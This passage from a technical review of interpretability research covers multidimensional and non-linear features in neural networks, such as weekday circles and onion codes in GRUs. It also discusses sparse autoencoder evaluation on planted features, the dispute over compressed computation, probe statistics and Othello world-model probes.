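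The irreducibility indices also show that the two dimensions form a single feature. No rotation reduces the mutual information between the coordinates below about 1.95 bits; for independent coordinates it would be 0. The fullest slab contains two of the seven days, or 29% of the values. If the plane held two equally common features that never occurred together, each on its own axis, a slab could contain at least half. The exact definition is less helpful, because it classifies any seven separate points in a plane as reducible. A line through two of the days leaves others off it, which divides the values into the two groups the definition describes.

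The days are harder to separate when their intensity varies. If Tuesday can be twice as strong as Monday, its reading on Monday's vector is 1.25, higher than Monday's own reading of 1. Once intensities vary by more than a factor of about 1.6, no read-off vector in the plane can separate the days. Adding a third dimension that records intensity turns the circle into a cone and solves the problem, because subtracting 0.8 times the intensity from each reading leaves a positive result only for the correct day.

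### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one direction. They grouped sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with similar decoder vectors, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and looked for irreducible shapes. In GPT-2, they found circles with weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century arranged in order. The first principal component (the direction of greatest variance) usually tracked intensity, so they suggest that the overall shape is best seen as a cone.

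The three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on a score that combined the two indices. Combining the indices differently moved the months down to 105th.

Correlations between words can produce a circle, as Prieto and colleagues found for the months of the year, so a circle does not prove that a network uses a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore tested models on questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, respectively. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has the circles.

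They then intervened on Mistral and Llama. They used a linear probe to find the plane in which the days or months formed a circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day or month, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day or month.

The plane found by Mistral's SAE worked nearly as well. The measure was the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative value means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8, the average was −2.01 for the SAE's plane and −2.58 for the probe's. When Engels and colleagues applied the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still worked (−2.32) but the probe's did not (0.03).

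Two further results fit Olah's account. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as the scaling rule requires. Olah had suggested that continuity would be evidence for a single multidimensional feature, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday.

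The interventions show that the plane carries information about the day of the week to later layers, but not that those layers treat the plane as a unit, because a layer could read the two coordinates separately. Engels and colleagues note that their definition of irreducibility is statistical and does not involve interventions. They also found few other interpretable multidimensional features and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

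### Positions stored by magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that, unlike circles, is not compatible with both of Olah's rules. Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep their memory in a single vector, to repeat up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it appeared, and stored its position by making the token's vector longer or shorter.

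Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the second token in a sequence has a tenth of the weight of the first. The sequence AB is then (1, 0.1) and BA is (0.1, 1). To decode AB, the network outputs the token with the larger component, A, and subtracts it. This leaves (0, 0.1), which the network decodes as B. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

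The activation vectors for the four possible sequences lie on a line in the order BB, BA, AB, AA. In that order, the feature "A comes second" is absent, present, absent and present, so no linear read-off can separate the sequences with the feature from those without it. Any linear read-off has a worst-case error of at least 1/2, which is no better than always guessing 1/2.

The additive model still holds, because "A comes first" adds (1, 0), "A comes second" adds (0.1, 0), and there is no residual. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the features are linearly represented but not linearly accessible. The GRU does not need linear access because it retrieves the tokens over several steps. But the code breaks the scaling rule, since multiplying the vector for "A comes first" by 0.1 gives the vector for "A comes second".

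Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by editing the final vector and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. The table gives the success rates by number of dimensions.

| What they edited | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
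| A token vector scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The test in the first row was harder because it changed about half the positions at once, while the other two tests changed one token at a time. But the second and third rows differ greatly in the small networks. Scaled edits also worked in the large networks, which do have linear subspaces, so their success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. The stronger evidence is that linear edits failed in the small networks. At 64 dimensions, linear and non-linear probes that read all the tokens at once also failed, while probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

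This is a narrow counterexample to the strong hypothesis. An onion code suits tasks that retrieve items in order, and it appeared only in small GRUs. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models might also need to compress features this way, but they did not test any.

### How sparse autoencoders cover curved features

Research since 2025 treats circles as one case of a feature manifold, a curved low-dimensional set of activation vectors whose points stand for different values of a property. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found curved arrangements in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, dates and colours. Moving an activation gradually from one value to another changed the model's output smoothly. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition.

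In the 2026 paper's model, an activation vector is a sum of points, one from each active manifold. The number of features is then no longer a useful measure of capacity because, as Olah noted, a curved feature contains infinitely many rays, any of which could count as a one-dimensional feature. The paper instead defines a layer as being in superposition if the dimensions of the subspaces that contain the manifolds add up to more than d.

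The paper also defines what it means for an SAE to capture a manifold. One small, fixed group G of latents must reconstruct every point on it to within ε:

‖a − Σ_{i∈G} z_i v_i‖ ≤ ε for every a on the manifold

A theorem guarantees that the manifold is captured if the reconstruction error is low, exactly k decoder vectors span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, and any two decoder vectors overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1). The theorem assumes an idealised encoder. ReLU latents cannot be negative, so two of them cover only a wedge of a plane, and a circle centred on zero needs at least three.

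SAEs can also tile a manifold, with different latents responding to different stretches of it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports that the loss of an SAE trained on a single circle kept falling slightly as latents were added, up to several dozen. A researcher who counted each latent as a feature would therefore find dozens of features in data that had only one.

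Tiling might also use up latents that could have represented rarer features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a manifold to n^−β. If β is less than α, adding latents to common manifolds reduces the loss so much that the share of latents used to discover new features tends towards zero. In a simulation with one such manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

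Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the toy data varied in intensity as well as angle, the SAEs stopped tiling and their loss levelled off early. This fits the weekday example, where a single cut-off no longer isolates a day once intensities vary enough. The circles in GPT-2 also vary in intensity, so the problem may be less serious in practice.

The 2026 paper found that SAEs on real models fall between capture and tiling. They represent a manifold with many redundant latents, only some of which are specific to a short stretch of it. The paper calls this dilution. To recover the manifolds, the paper groups latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another. Grouping them by the similarity of their decoder vectors, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss some manifolds.

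### What redefining a feature costs

One can reply to each counterexample that the representation is linear once we choose the right feature. For circles, Engels and colleagues agree that the features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and deny only that one dimension is enough. The circles therefore count against Smith's strong hypothesis, which concerns single directions, but not against Olah's account.

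The claim that the seven weekday features are really one circular feature can also be tested. It is true only if the days lie in calendar order around a circle in a plane, the angle determines the model's answer, and times between two days fall between the points for those days. Similarly, the redefined feature in the Othello network described earlier, "mine or the opponent's", could be tested on games the probe had not seen.

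The same reply is much less convincing for the onion code. We could define a feature as the position-weighted sum of all the tokens, which a linear function would read perfectly, but this feature is just the activation vector under another name. Every coordinate of every activation vector would also count as a linear feature, so if researchers may define features after seeing the activations, no network could fail the test. Allowing more dimensions causes a similar problem, since any feature fits in a subspace of d dimensions. A claim about multidimensional features therefore needs a limit on their dimension as well as a tolerance.

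In the discussion of *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that people often rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. He argued that the strong version is useful because evidence can count against it. In a later review, he wrote that he should have been more confident and should have called the hypothesis wrong.

Smith's essay also raises the possibility that a chess program could follow the rule for how knights move without any activation that represents the rule, because the knowledge is spread through the computation. Definitions of linear representation apply only to what a layer's activation vector contains, so they would not cover such knowledge, whichever features were chosen.

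## Tests on data whose features are known

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against them. They therefore also test their methods on synthetic data with known features. They choose the feature vectors φ_i, draw sparse feature values f_i(x), combine them as in the additive model, and give the method only the resulting activation vectors. They can then measure the error in a feature's value and the angle between a learned direction and the true one.

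### Matching learned directions to true ones

The usual score for a planted feature is the highest cosine similarity between its vector and any of the SAE's decoder vectors:

match_i = max_j (φ_i · v_j) / (‖φ_i‖ ‖v_j‖)

Researchers report either the average score over all features, called the mean maximum cosine similarity, or the share of features that score above a cut-off such as 0.8.

An average score has to be compared with chance, because with 3,200 random decoder vectors in 100 dimensions, the best match for any given direction has a cosine of about 0.35. The score also leaves out latents that match no feature, and it allows two similar features to match the same latent.

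Its main weakness is that it ignores the encoder, so a latent can point in exactly the right direction and still be inactive when its feature is present. In the four-feature example of absorption in the section on unique lists, the latent for feature 0 had the correct decoder vector but was inactive whenever feature 1 was present. Feature 0 would still score 1. Feature 1, whose latent pointed along the sum of the two vectors, would score 0.71, and the average over all four features would be 0.93.

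### Words as planted features

Planted features are usually independent of one another, unlike the words in a text. Prieto and colleagues took their features from real text to keep its correlations. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after discarding very common ones such as prepositions. They cut the text into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each word is a binary feature that equals 1 if the word occurs in the block. They trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to pass these features through a narrow layer. They used about 1.6 million blocks and tested layer widths including 200, 800 and 1,000 dimensions.

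The networks arranged the feature vectors of correlated words so that interference helped to reconstruct the words. For example, suppose two words always occur together, and a one-dimensional layer gives each the feature vector 1/√2 (about 0.71). When both are present, each word's reading is exactly 1, with (1/√2)² = 0.5 coming from the word itself and 0.5 from interference by the other word.

The same thing happens in larger linear networks when the features vary in at most d independent ways, which makes exact linear recovery possible. With each feature measured from its average, the interference in its reading is then (1 − ‖φ_i‖²) f_i(x), the part of the signal that the feature's own vector leaves out. Features in real text only roughly meet the limit of d independent ways, so the network also needs its ReLU and negative biases to remove false positives.

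The word "Christmas" shows both effects. When it is the only word in the input, the network outputs about 0.2 for it instead of 1. In 81% of the validation blocks that contain "Christmas", other words such as "December" bring the output closer to 1. When the related words appear without "Christmas", the bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading.

Narrow layers and weight decay favour this arrangement. Using a ReLU to filter out interference requires feature vectors with a norm of about 1, so the squared norms add up to roughly the number of features represented. In the linear solution, they add up to only d. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

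Helpful interference did not by itself let a linear decoder recover more words than the layer had dimensions. At a width of 800, with a lenient R² threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. Together these come to nearly six words per dimension, but recovering most of them requires a non-linear decoder.

The layer can arrange words sensibly without representing each one accurately. Even words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning. The network had placed them near related words but hadn't stored enough information to tell them apart.

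### When interference is not noise

Several measures from earlier sections count all overlap between features as harmful, even when it causes no reading error. In the two-word example, every product r_i · φ_j is 0.5 if each feature vector serves as its own read-off vector. Both readings are perfect, but the matrix of products is far from the identity, and the sharing measure of Elhage and colleagues is 0.5 for each word.

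Counting features by their norms can also undercount them. In a linear solution with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the average squared norm is 0.02, or a norm of about 0.14. Most words would fall below Liu and colleagues' cut-off of 1/2, including words that the network can reconstruct from their context.

Definitions that limit the decoder's error avoid this problem because helpful interference reduces the error, but their results depend on the inputs. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the usual supporting words are missing. In the two-word example, if the first word occurs alone, both readings are 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A guarantee for every combination of k active features covers all such cases, so it has to treat interference as noise, while a definition based on average error over ordinary text does not have to.

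### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Researchers can also use planted features to test whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random feature vectors in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data.

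When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number of active latents for every input.

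They then varied the frequencies over more than four orders of magnitude, which is closer to real data. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the squared error, so an SAE can miss thousands of them and still reconstruct the activations fairly well.

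The planted features in these two tests were independent. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose planted features are correlated.

| SAE | Variance explained, 20 active latents | Mean best cosine, 20 active latents | Variance explained, 100 active latents | Mean best cosine, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 | 94.7% | 0.83 |
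| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 | 88.9% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 | 89.1% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 | 84.0% | 0.38 |

TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explain almost the same amount of variance, but their direction scores are 0.64 and 0.49. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor measure of how well an SAE has found the features.

### SAEs that stay close to random

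Language models have no planted features to check SAEs against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with restricted ones. In one version, they fixed the decoder vectors at random values drawn to match the covariance of real activations, and in another, they fixed the encoder vectors at random values. In a third, they trained the decoder vectors but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B.

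| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well one latent, chosen from the whole SAE, identifies a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as its language. The SAE whose decoder was kept near its random initialization scored 0.88 on a test of how well a language model can describe the latents, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

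Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the restricted SAEs "match" trained ones. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent accuracy and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons do not show that the versions are equal, because each version had only three training runs.

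The SAE near its random start can also learn more than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, which is a very close match for a 2,304-dimensional space. Its encoder is also unrestricted, so its latents may activate on genuine features even if their decoder directions are odd. The version with a random encoder is a stricter test, because training can change only two things, when its latents activate and what they write. It still scored well above chance, and about 30% of its latents were fairly easy to describe.

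Interpreting these scores therefore requires a random baseline. The best of 73,728 random readings reaches an accuracy of 0.64, so an accuracy of 0.72 is weaker evidence of a learned feature than it first appears. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

### New combinations of familiar features

If an SAE has learned the true features, it should still recognise them in combinations it has never seen. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* by withholding some combinations from training. When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A classifier then predicted from the recovered values whether feature 1 was above 0.5.

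The task is solvable, since a sparse optimisation method called FISTA, which solves a separate problem for each input, reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations when given the true feature vectors. It did so for every list from 50 to 10,000 features. Linear probes did worse. They could score well in training by relying on features that usually accompanied feature 1, but this failed on the new combinations. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over probes on the raw activations.

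To find out which half of the SAE was responsible, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept its decoder vectors and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This barely helped, because many of the decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions and a better encoder cannot make up for that.

Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between estimating feature values with FISTA and adjusting the feature vectors, did better on small problems. With up to 500 features, it reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for linear probes. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between its vectors and the true ones was only about 0.25. More training data helped this method but not the SAEs.

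Vompa argues instead that the SAEs failed because one-step encoders can read only linearly accessible features. The replacement test is evidence against this as a complete explanation, since the same decoder still failed with a non-linear encoder. But an SAE learns its encoder and decoder together, so a weak encoder may have caused the decoder to learn the wrong directions, and replacing the encoder after training cannot rule that out.

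### The dispute over compressed computation

Researchers have also used planted tasks to test whether networks compute more functions than they have neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced compressed computation, a toy model with 100 sparse inputs and 50 ReLU neurons. The network had to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for every input x_i. A connection around the neurons carried the inputs straight to the output, so the neurons only had to compute the ReLU terms.

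Without superposition, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and none of the others. Active inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so a ReLU that isn't computed has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is active. The average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this, which seemed to show that it was computing in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the connection around the neurons. Braun and colleagues had stored the 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlapped slightly, so the connection leaked a little of each input into the other outputs. Training the neurons to correct these leaks is equivalent to training them on the target

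y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. The network could lower its error by fitting part of Mx, without computing any extra ReLUs.

The deciding test was to set M to zero, removing the mixing. If the network had been computing 100 ReLUs in superposition, its error on sparse inputs should still have been below 0.083, but it no longer was. To check whether the mixing had merely helped training find a good solution, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without. Its error went straight back to 0.083. With mixing, the error fell as M grew, up to a point, but that comparison is less decisive because 0.083 is the right baseline only when M is zero.

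Their result left open whether such a network can compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Computing 50 ReLUs and ignoring the rest gave a fourth-power loss about 28 times higher than the network's. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 up produced the same kind of solution, while squared error still produced a network that ignored half the inputs.

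The exponent in the error measure matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One error of 0.5 and 25 errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, 0.25, but their sums of fourth powers are 0.0625 and 0.0025. The same network can therefore look worse or better than one without superposition, depending on the exponent.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does it. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To test this, they placed the neuron values produced by one input on a second input's neurons, and the strongest output was always the one for the second input. A network rebuilt from these sets and three numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the original. The solution is approximate because the network consistently outputs less than the true ReLU, which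 limits interference.

These shared sets resemble the random connections in Hänni and colleagues' construction for universal AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs. But Li and colleagues cite Newgas (2025), who trained small networks on this task and found that the learned solutions need not use the mechanism from the theory. They add that having more outputs than neurons does not by itself show computation in superposition. For example, the compressed-computation model had twice as many outputs as neurons but failed the test.

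### How closely planted data resembles a language model

Most planted data follows the additive model exactly. It has no residual, each feature has one direction, and the researcher knows how many features there are. None of this is guaranteed in a language model, where some features lie on circles, so a method that succeeds on planted data may fail there. For example, TopK had a large advantage with planted features but not on Gemma-2-2B, where restricted TopK SAEs again scored close to the trained one.

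A failure on planted data is more informative, but it may not carry over to language models either. Korznikov and colleagues' data is harder than a language model's activations in at least one respect, although they argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. Their data has one active feature for every five dimensions, while their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had one active latent for every 14. With 20 of 3,200 equally common features active, even basis pursuit with the true feature vectors would need more than 100 dimensions to recover the values reliably. Gemma's features could be easier to recover if they are as sparse as its SAE latents.

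The bag-of-words data has realistic correlations and word frequencies, but its features are words that the researchers chose. The network only has to reproduce its input, whereas a language model has to predict the next word and may need features that don't correspond to any single word. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a small transformer, but they had trained it to recall which words had appeared so far. These results make it plausible that correlations shape the geometry of language models, but they don't show how much of that geometry the correlations explain.

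Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of real text that withholds known combinations of concepts to test methods on them. On Gemma-2-2B, they could therefore compare methods only on familiar kinds of text, where classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy, linear probes 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. These differences are much smaller than those seen with planted features, but the comparison did not include the unusual combinations that had exposed the larger differences.

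## Tests on trained language models

To test a trained language model, researchers have to supply the true values to compare readings with, which are already known when features are planted. They usually choose a property that people can judge, such as whether a statement is true, and check how well a linear function of the activations predicts it.

### From a definition to a measurement

In a probe test, the researcher chooses a feature, labels a set of inputs with its value, and records the activation vector for each input at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits a read-off vector and a constant on some of the inputs and measures the error on the rest.

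The choice of layer affects the result. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which probes worked best in middle layers, in one case the 15th of 28. The proofs that training favours linear representations cover only the last layer, so they do not explain this.

The error measure has to match the definition. Accuracy only tests for linear separability. A test of ε-linear representation has to record the largest error, and it should choose the read-off vector that minimizes this error.

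Probes need to be tested on new inputs because a linear function can usually fit any labels when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) fitted probes to 5,120-dimensional activations from LLaMA-2-13B on about 2,400 statements. Only a probe's accuracy on the 600 held-out statements could therefore indicate whether it had found a real pattern.

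A probe may also learn the task from its training examples instead of reading an answer that the layer already contains. Lee and colleagues describe a check by Hewitt and Liang, who compared a probe's score on the real task with its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. A much higher score on the real task suggests that the score reflects the representation rather than the probe's ability to learn the task.

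### What a finite sample can show

The definition of ε-linear representation covers every input in a set X. One input with too large an error refutes the claim that a model meets the definition, but successful tests confirm it only if they cover all of X.

Random sampling can still give an upper bound on how often failures occur. If the error exceeds ε on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p is above about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. A test with no failures in n inputs therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

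For 600 inputs this limit is 0.5%. For a million inputs it is three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion tokens. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. In theoretical work, X usually contains every combination of up to k active features, and ordinary text then covers only a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of X.

The limit rises slowly with the number of features tested. To be 95% confident about all m features together, one can use ln(20m)/n instead of 3/n. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, and for 5,121 features the limit is about 11.5/n. Naming and labeling that many features would be the harder part of showing superposition this way.

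Testing a probe on rare features requires much larger samples. If a feature is present on one input in 1,000, a million random inputs contain only about 1,000 examples of it, so finding them all shows that the probe misses fewer than 0.3% of such inputs. If the probe also wrongly reports the feature on 1% of the inputs that lack it, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and more than 90% of its detections are wrong. Researchers often use test sets in which half the inputs have the feature, which provides more examples but hides the high share of false detections.

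The 3/n rule also assumes independent inputs. Some of Marks's probes scored below 50% on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, although guessing should score about 50%. According to the discussion of the post, the cause was the way the data were split. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set contains all five true ones and three false ones, a probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true. It would then misclassify the two test statements, which are both false.

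### How the choice of feature decides the result

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes OthelloGPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Non-linear probes could read the board position from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the representation was non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes work well when each piece is labelled as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or the opponent's.

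| Labels for each square | Probe | First layer | Fifth layer | Seventh layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Mine, opponent's or empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The linear probe's score of 75% counts empty squares, which make up about 47% of the board averaged over a full game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece at random would score about 73%, so the linear probe recovered very little information about colour.

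The black/white labels differ from the mine/opponent's labels by an XOR with whose turn it is. A piece is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and White is to move. A linear function cannot compute a piece's color from one value for ownership and another for whose turn it is, but a non-linear probe can.

Two other papers support the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%, and reports that a linear probe worked even on a model with one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used an unsupervised method to match the models' representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

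Changing the labels after a failed test is risky because it can make the same representation count as linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Probe accuracy cannot show which description is more natural for the network, so the new labels need other evidence, such as the interventions described below.

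### How training data affects linearity

Training data help to predict which facts have a simple linear representation in a language model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose training data are public.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tests whether, for each relation, a single linear map plus a constant can replace the model's computation. The map takes the activation vector for the subject ("France") in a middle layer and estimates the final activation vector, from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). It was calculated from the model's derivatives at eight examples. The map was then used to edit the activation vectors of other subjects, for example to make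 the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The relation's causality score is the proportion of these edits that worked.

In the OLMo models, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The average score exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects had appeared together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held even early in training, so the score depended on the number of joint appearances so far rather than on how long the model had been training.

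A model can answer questions about a relation correctly without representing the relation linearly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

Merullo and colleagues also used how linear a relation was to estimate how often its terms appeared in the training data. For relations left out of the fitting, about 70% of their estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. An estimator fitted to OLMo achieved 65% on GPT-J, compared with 42% for one that used the model's output probabilities.

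These results concern relations rather than single features. A linear map that works for many countries does not show that a layer represents any particular property of a country to within ε. Lee and colleagues' definition covers such maps, though, by taking the object's activation vector as the feature's value. The evidence is also correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data to see whether linearity changed.

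### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Unlike a probe for one feature, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct the whole activation vector. Its reconstruction error estimates the residual in the additive model. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

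A linear map was fitted on 150,000 activation vectors to predict a sparse autoencoder's error vector from the activation vector. On another 97,000 activation vectors, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. A linear probe for the error's squared length did better, explaining 70–95% of the variance in squared length.

Part of the reason may be that the SAEs make their reconstructions too small. If an SAE always returned 90% of the activation vector, the error would be the other 10%, which a linear map could predict perfectly. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation vector, so shrinkage is not the whole explanation. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The linearly predictable error was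 smaller in larger SAEs, as expected if part of it came from features that the smaller SAEs had no latent for.

By contrast, the remaining, non-linear error in middle layers stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. A new SAE trained on the non-linear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. Using a stronger encoder with the same decoder vectors reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the non-linear part.

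It would be a mistake to treat the non-linear error as a measure of non-linear features in the network. The error is a − â, where â is the SAE's reconstruction. A linear map can predict a from a perfectly, so its best prediction of the error is a minus its best prediction of â. Subtracting this from the error gives

non-linear error = (best linear prediction of â) − â

The non-linear error is the non-linear part of the SAE's output with its sign reversed. A purely linear autoencoder would have no non-linear error, however bad its reconstructions were. An SAE could recover every sparse feature exactly and still have non-linear error if the activation vector also contained dense noise in the same dimensions, because a linear map cannot fully separate the noise from the features. Engels and colleagues note that the non-linear error partly depends on the SAE's output.

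When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error restored. An earlier study by Gurnee had suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful because they damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used a better random baseline and found that the damage no longer looked abnormally high.

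An SAE can also do worse than a plain probe because it leaves out part of the activation vector, whereas the probe reads the whole vector and uses labels to choose its direction. The difference was small when Barin-Pacela and colleagues used many latents together on familiar kinds of text. Korznikov and colleagues found, on the same model, that relying on a single latent is harder. These results give little reason to prefer an SAE for a feature that someone has already labelled, but an SAE has the advantage that it can suggest features nobody thought to label.

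### Presence and use

A probe can show that a layer contains information about a feature, but not that the model uses it. The second half of Lee and colleagues' definition therefore requires the researcher to specify an intervention on the activation vector, such as adding a multiple of some direction. The model uses the representation if this intervention changes its output as a real change in the feature would.

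Lee and colleagues compare this with three conditions from a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, who studied pairs of words such as "king" and "queen":

- **Subspace.** The differences between the paired vectors all lie along a shared direction v.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention.** Adding a multiple of v changes the concept in the model's output and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

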